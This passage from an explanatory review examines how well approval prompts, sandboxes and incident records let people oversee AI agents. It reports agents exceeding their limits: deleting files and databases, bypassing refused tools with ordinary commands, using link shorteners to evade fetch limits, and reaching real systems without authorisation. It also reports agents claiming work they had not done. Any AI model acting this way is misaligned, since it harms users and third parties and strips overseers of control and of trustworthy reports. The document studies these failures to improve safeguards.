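| Skim them | 33.6% |
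| Approve by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Check unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |

One interviewee who reads each request called it "exhausting". Another said that approving something every 10 seconds defeats the point of working faster.

People probably overstate how careful they are in surveys. While 73% of survey respondents said they fully understood what agents do, almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their answers, described their understanding as partial or absent. The claim that people look more closely at risky requests also fits poorly with the earlier survey, in which developers of critical systems reported approving more actions without close review.

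Respondents were clearer about what they would never allow, with 61.7% naming access to sensitive data, 58.9% email or other personal information, 56.1% administrator privileges and 23.4% deletion. A designer could turn limits like these into settings and enforce them without asking the user again. But the limits depend on the task, since an agent can't tidy an inbox without reading email. Yan's participants also approved many actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take.

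Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. This complicates Yan's suggestion that software could offer a standing rule after a user has approved several similar messages. The offer would reach a tired user just when they most wanted the questions to stop, and accepting it would turn their approvals into a permanent permission.

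### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) analysed 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026. A language model found 4,367 posts in which someone described an agent not doing what they expected, and sorted 6,623 separate failures into 23 types. In a check against human judgement, the model was usually right when it identified a failure, but it missed about a third of failures.

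The most common complaints were that the agent kept running without making progress (15.4%), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from an approved plan (11.5%) and reported work it had not done (10.3%). Departures from approved plans limit what users gain from checking plans closely, because a plan that the software does not enforce is only another instruction, which the model may not follow.

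Complaints that an agent took a consequential step without asking were more than three times as common as complaints that it asked needlessly (276 against 81). These counts may understate how many users dislike prompts, since many switch them off and may do so instead of complaining, and a needless question gives people little to post about.

To test how far such counts can be trusted, the researchers recruited 73 experienced users. When asked to recall a failure they had experienced, only 36 described a specific one. Each participant then read short scenarios for five failure types and reported whether they had experienced them. The answers were unrelated to what people had recalled unprompted or to the Reddit counts. Of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery, 13 said they had experienced it, but no participant had mentioned it unprompted.

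Participants also judged the most severe failures to be the hardest to notice. Flattery appears on the screen, but an agent can bypass a security control without the user seeing it. Only 5 of 17 people said that this had happened to them, and only 1 of 14 had seen an agent expose private information. Those figures may be low because people can report only what they noticed. Only 14 to 17 people judged each type of failure, so the individual rates are rough, but the pattern counts against relying on users to notice failures.

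### Agents that damaged files

The Reddit failures were often just annoyances. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* focuses on damage, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents mishandling files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 a demonstrated attack and 83 a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers assigned each report one or more causes.

| Cause | Reports | Example |
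|---|---|---|
| Model took the wrong action | 130 | It deleted files when asked to rename them |
| Model ignored or lost an instruction | 56 | A long session's summary left out a rule |
| Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led the agent to leak secrets |
| Safeguard bypassed or badly fitted | 147 | After a file-reading tool refused, the agent opened the file with an ordinary command |
| Fixed rules too loose or too strict | 130 | Free access to the project let the agent discard unsaved work |
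| User had approved everything in advance | 80 | The prompts were off |
| Prompt did not show the effect | 31 | The request named a script but not what it would do |

Flaws in the software around the model contributed to 218 of the 290 reported incidents, and users contributed to 105. These counts do not show that users are less often at fault, because 205 of the reports came from GitHub, where programmers report bugs to a product's developers. Someone who had turned off every check may be less inclined to file a bug.

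Advance approval appears in 80 of the 290 reports (28%), and 25% of Claude Code sessions start without checks. Comparing these figures does not show whether switching checks off is harmful, because they cover different products and periods, and the 290 reports include weaknesses with no victim.

Strict protections sometimes led to the losses they were meant to prevent, because users turned them off. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off delete protection so that the agent could clear out duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. Sandboxes also blocked tests and builds, and the software then offered to rerun the command without the sandbox. Repeated offers led some users to disable the sandbox altogether.

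Where the outcome was known, 40% of the damage was partly or wholly irreversible. The researchers therefore built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also prompts the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because a leak can't be undone. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, and in the other 3 the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions. The user still has to review the changes, but only once and with their effects visible. Like trying a command in a sandbox first, this approach suits files better than payments or emails.

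### Three failures and their safeguards

Summer Yue lost emails after an instruction dropped out of her agent's context, as happened in 28 of the 290 file reports. A model that follows instructions better would not prevent this, because the instruction is no longer there to follow. Her second safeguard was the chat window, which showed her the agent's commands as a confirmation prompt would, but gave her no way to refuse them. The screenshot that Willison reproduced shows the commands arriving on her phone, including one labelled as a "nuclear option" to delete everything older than 15 February that was not on a list to keep.

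On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed a different set of failures, some of them on websites run by American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real site, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, beginning "I may have information regarding this case", and left the name and contact fields blank.

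Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In these cases it had relied on the model to recognise which actions were out of bounds, and on obstacles that the model treated as problems to solve. The shortened links resemble the file reports in which an agent that was denied one command used another with the same effect. Limiting how a request is worded does not limit what it reaches. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting live web access for internal evaluations. This is a hard limit, but it means the tests no longer resemble ordinary use of the web.

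A hard limit works only if it is in place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The model's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. The people running the tests believed the sandbox made attacks on real systems impossible, so they had no reason to watch for them. Checking that the connection was closed would have protected those systems better than watching the model.

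### What the records leave out

A company can miss incidents when it searches its own logs. Anthropic's first scan for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three. It overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Staff came across that set while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation group. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Outsiders can't repeat that search, and they can't easily check the judgement that the October cases did little harm, since Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request.

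Companies also choose which successes to publish. Anthropic's August announcement describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, the agent tried to end processes across roughly two thousand units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have destroyed running training jobs. In another, the agent sought full administrative control after a request for read-only access to billing. The announcement gives no comparable account of harmful actions that the reviewer let through at Anthropic.

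Public incident databases have the opposite bias, because nobody reports an action that a user refused or a reviewer blocked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws on 695 incidents from two such databases. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene. To learn from such a case, a designer needs to know whether the software asked for approval, what the request showed and whether the agent was working in the background. Incident reports rarely record these details consistently, so the researchers could sort cases only into low and high autonomy.

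Incident reports can also lose the cause of a failure. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor with a machine-written summary, attributes the deletion of Yue's emails to an agent that ignored her safety rule. Yue herself said the rule had been lost, which calls for a different remedy.

The databases miss many cases too. One listed 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other listed 16, with only 6 in both. If the two had collected cases independently, that overlap would imply about 53 such incidents in all (20 × 16 ÷ 6), of which they had recorded 30. The true total is probably higher, because well-known cases tend to appear in both, which inflates the overlap. The estimate also covers only incidents that someone made public.

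Most of these sources also describe people who write software. Mittal and colleagues looked for Reddit communities devoted to agents for writing, research and office administration, and found them tiny and mostly inactive. Anthropic's usage figures cover only Claude Code, not the apps in which people give an agent access to their mail and documents.
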